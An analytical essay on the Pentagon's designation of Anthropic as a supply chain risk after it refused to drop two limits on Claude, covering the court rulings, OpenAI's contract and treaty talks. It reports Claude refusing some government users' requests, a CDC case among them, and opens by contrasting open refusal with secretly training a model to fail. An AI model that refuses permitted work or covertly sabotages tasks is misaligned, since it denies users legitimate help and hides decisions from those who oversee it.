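An engineer who secretly trained a model to fail at military tasks would be acting very differently from one who resigned, because nobody else would know about the decision and so nobody could overrule or correct it. The judges in Anthropic's case later disagreed about the difference between open refusal and hidden sabotage.

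### How Anthropic came to refuse

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed. The Pentagon had used special government versions of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for them allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at first, and its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

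In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

Anthropic has more authority to judge what its models can't do than to judge whether surveillance law is adequate. A manufacturer usually knows its product's limits better than its customers do, and a customer who ignores its warning may kill people by accident. The adequacy of surveillance law is a political question on which an AI company has no more standing than anyone else, though it can still decline to help with something it thinks is wrong.

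On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because a department that considered Claude too dangerous to use would not treat it as essential.

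Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced on social media that no defence contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the following day. According to Lawfare, the only publicly known earlier use of such powers was against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, and no American company is known to have been designated before.

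### The two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the first designation was unlawful. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government first argued that Anthropic could access Claude after the military installed it, but later backed away from that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which it based largely on the company's criticism in the press.

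Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and applied the law on supply chain risks too broadly. She noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and had told it the two sides were "very close", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. She accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but objected to the penalties.

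On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read this law to cover the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. On their reading, the law doesn't require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

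Anthropic had argued that it cannot switch Claude off remotely. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also cited restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One case occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

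The department's memorandum also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Defense News reported that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation.

The majority found no retaliation. It concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that any failure to give earlier notice did no harm, because Anthropic had since contested the decision and lost. In the majority's view, it was up to the president and the secretary to decide how to balance the dangers of using AI against the dangers of going without it.

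Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something subversive and deceptive, like the law's other verbs, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

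The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the first law, which defines the risk more narrowly. Both courts had to decide only what the government could do to a company that refused to let Claude be used in an autonomous weapon, not whether that use would be right.

Henderson has the better argument about what such a law should cover, even if the majority is right about its wording. Every developer shapes how its next model behaves, so the majority's test could apply to any of them. A department that fears a change in the next version can test that version before installing it, although a well-hidden fault might go undetected. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" during the oral argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The description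 is fair, but it applies equally to Claude's replacements.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups do. The request was still pending on 20 November, and the second designation stands in the meantime. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

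### What other developers accepted

Google, OpenAI and xAI soon agreed to put their models on classified networks. OpenAI signed on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added wording on surveillance on 2 March. It claimed stronger safeguards than Anthropic's.

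| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Use within Anthropic's policy for national security customers | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
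| Enforcement | The contract | The contract, safeguards that OpenAI runs on cloud servers, and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

OpenAI also told the public that nobody would use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published clause is weaker, because it forbids this use only where another rule requires human control. The main such rule, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack.

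OpenAI relies more on its technical safeguards. It says a weapon would need a model on board, and it supplies its models only through the cloud. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, objects that a model in a data centre could steer a weapon remotely, as a human drone pilot does. This is correct, but a weapon that depends on a link is useless once an enemy jams the link, so the cloud-only restriction would still rule out some of the weapons that armies most want.

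OpenAI's safeguards also complicate the majority's reasoning in the Anthropic case. Anthropic could not intervene in its government model's operation once the department had the model. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safeguards and can update them while the military is using the model. If the danger is that a supplier might interrupt an operation, OpenAI seems better able to do so than Anthropic was. The department may reasonably trust OpenAI more because it accepted the "lawful" clause, but then the test is the company's agreement with the department rather than its power over the model.

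The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. The Pentagon says only that the document was not the final version and that the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI. Outsiders cannot check these accounts because the government redacted the corresponding passage in the later contract.

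The request could have a legitimate purpose. A bomb disposal team can't use a model that refuses to discuss explosives, and disease researchers were badly served by one that refused their questions about dangerous germs. But the document did not specify which requests the models should stop refusing. Asking for fewer refusals when medics ask about nerve gas is easy to defend, while asking for fewer across all of "national security" could cover an order that a conscientious officer would refuse.

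### Whether companies should set limits at all

The argument against Anthropic's position that deserves most attention is about democracy:

1. In a democracy, people who answer to voters should decide how the armed forces fight.
2. A company that restricts how the forces may use its product makes part of that decision itself.
3. So companies should not impose such restrictions.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a version of this argument and adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if the supplier means no harm. Some critics of the Pentagon share the worry. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies were gaining power over decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations", including the choice of safeguards.

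Premise 1 is right, as an incident in 2022 shows. Ukraine wanted to attack Russian ships near Crimea with naval drones that relied on Starlink, the satellite network owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk refused a request to extend Starlink's coverage there because he feared the attack would escalate the war. Whether or not he judged well, no voter in Ukraine or the United States had given him the authority to decide.

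Anthropic's limits were less intrusive, because a company has much less power when it writes a limit into a contract before a war than when it can decide during a battle. Anthropic stated its limits in advance, they applied to two broad uses, and the department could plan around them or use another supplier. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation, although the department's memorandum suggests otherwise.

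Premise 2 is also less convincing when the customer has other suppliers. In 2016, for example, Pfizer restricted the sale of its drugs to stop American states from using them in executions. The death penalty was lawful and elected legislatures had approved it, yet few people thought Pfizer had usurped the legislatures' power. Some states continued executions with drugs from other sources or with other methods. Hegseth said that he, too, had other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one.

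A company's refusal comes closer to a veto when nobody else can do the work, or when all the capable companies refuse together. In those cases an elected government has a stronger claim to step in, particularly if the country is under attack. But it would have to show that it needs the company's model and that no narrower system would do, and it should act through a law debated by the legislature. The Defense Production Act lets US presidents require a steel mill, for example, to fill military orders first. It is far from clear whether a president could use the Act to force a company to retrain a model against the company's own safety advice.

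A company may refuse to sell for a use it thinks wrong, and should state its limits openly before the customer depends on the product. A government may refuse to buy on those terms, but it goes too far when it also tries to ruin the company, as Hegseth did when he told contractors to stop even their non-military dealings with Anthropic. If governments can punish refusal this way, companies will have little practical ability to refuse, and the next one will have good reason not to mention what its model can't do safely.

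The argument from democracy is also awkward for companies that gave up their limits. Under the 2025 contracts, the companies are supposed to inform the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on where AI is heading and forecast the dangers of their own products. Khlaaf called the forecasting a conflict of interest. A company that helps write the Pentagon's strategy may influence military policy more than one that declines two uses.

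### Where "lawful" is too weak

A limit of "any lawful use" leaves decisions to legislators and courts, which seems reasonable if the law has caught up with the technology.

American agencies can buy many kinds of personal data from private companies and analyse it without a warrant. The Astral Codex Ten post explains that cost used to provide much of the protection, because no agency could afford to have people read millions of messages. A language model can read that many, so it could search a purchased collection for critics of the government who had never used an obvious keyword, or give every citizen a score for "presumed loyalty". Congress never voted to allow this, but it also passed no law against it when nobody could do it.

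OpenAI's March wording partly closes the gap by mentioning purchased data. But it prohibits only intentional surveillance, and it refers to existing law, so a lawyer could dispute how much it adds.

The general law of war restricts every attack, including those using autonomous weapons, but the American rules written specifically for such weapons are mostly Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. A contract that allows the Pentagon any lawful use therefore lets it set some of its own limits. OpenAI says its contract fixes the rules as they stood when it signed. The lawyer the anonymous readers consulted doubted this, because the opening clause refers to "applicable law" without a date.

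Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that a bad law should be replaced with a better one, and that a company's terms of service are a poor substitute. In the long run this is true, and it is a reason for Congress to legislate and for companies to give way once it has, at least on matters of policy. But it does not follow that a company must help with a new form of surveillance in the years before Congress acts. The elected government also includes the legislature, so a defence secretary's preference is not the same as a democratic decision.

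### Secrecy and consent

Voters can't hold anyone to account for a decision they don't know about. The Intercept had to sue to obtain the contracts. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. The documents released so far for Google and xAI contain no such section, though their contracts for classified networks are not yet public. The Intercept reports that when a critic pressed OpenAI's head of national security partnerships for the wording of the company's deal, she replied that she was not obliged to share it.

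Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew how often a model misses a camouflaged launcher would use more camouflage. Democracies normally handle such secrets by letting a few legislators and inspectors see them on the public's behalf. This is a tolerable substitute for public disclosure if those people get the documents, but Senator Warren's complaint about the missing details suggests that they often don't.

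There is less reason to keep the rules on permitted uses secret, because knowing that a contract forbids mass surveillance does not help anyone hide a missile. OpenAI has already published its main clauses without obvious damage to national security. The Pentagon could publish the corresponding clauses for every supplier, so that voters would at least know what their government has asked to be allowed to do.

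### The treaty talks

An American law would not bind Russia or China, and American voters do not represent the people American weapons might kill. States acting together have a better claim to represent everyone at risk, although many of their governments are unelected. Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs.

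Well over a hundred states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a binding treaty before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The UN secretary-general had asked for one by the end of that year. In late 2025 more than 150 states voted for a General Assembly resolution supporting progress towards negotiations. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. Both have long argued that the existing law of war is enough.

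States under this convention decide by consensus, so a single government can block any decision. Løvold reported that Russia and the United States blocked legal rules at the conference. The agreed mandate to "elaborate" an instrument could lead to a binding protocol or to a declaration that governments are free to ignore. The consensus rule keeps powerful states in the negotiations, but it also gives a veto to the governments most likely to build the weapons.

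For now, the mandate limits neither development nor use, and a later agreement might well cover only use. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans their use and transfer but does not mention developing them. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, then clarified that it did not mean a ban on developing or producing them. Under the principles that states adopted in 2019, any measures should also not hamper peaceful uses of the technology, and nearly every developer of a general-purpose model could cite that principle.

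The talks also cover only autonomous weapons. They exclude language models that rank targets for an officer and general-purpose models that a company is still training, so even an ambitious treaty would probably not regulate either.

Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines did. That treaty bans development and production as well as use. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five European members, including Finland and Poland, decided to leave. States find it easiest to keep to such a treaty when they don't expect to need the weapon, and many governments have concluded from Ukraine's experience that they will need autonomous drones.

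The chemical weapons treaty might be a better model for technology with many uses. It bans toxic chemicals unless they are for permitted purposes, so a factory may make chlorine to purify water but not to fill shells. A treaty on AI could similarly forbid adapting a model to hunt people but allow the same model to translate and write code. Inspection would be harder than it is for chlorine, for the reasons Hickey gives. Such a treaty would also leave open whether anyone may build AGI. The talks in Geneva do not cover that question, and in most countries a company does not need permission to try.
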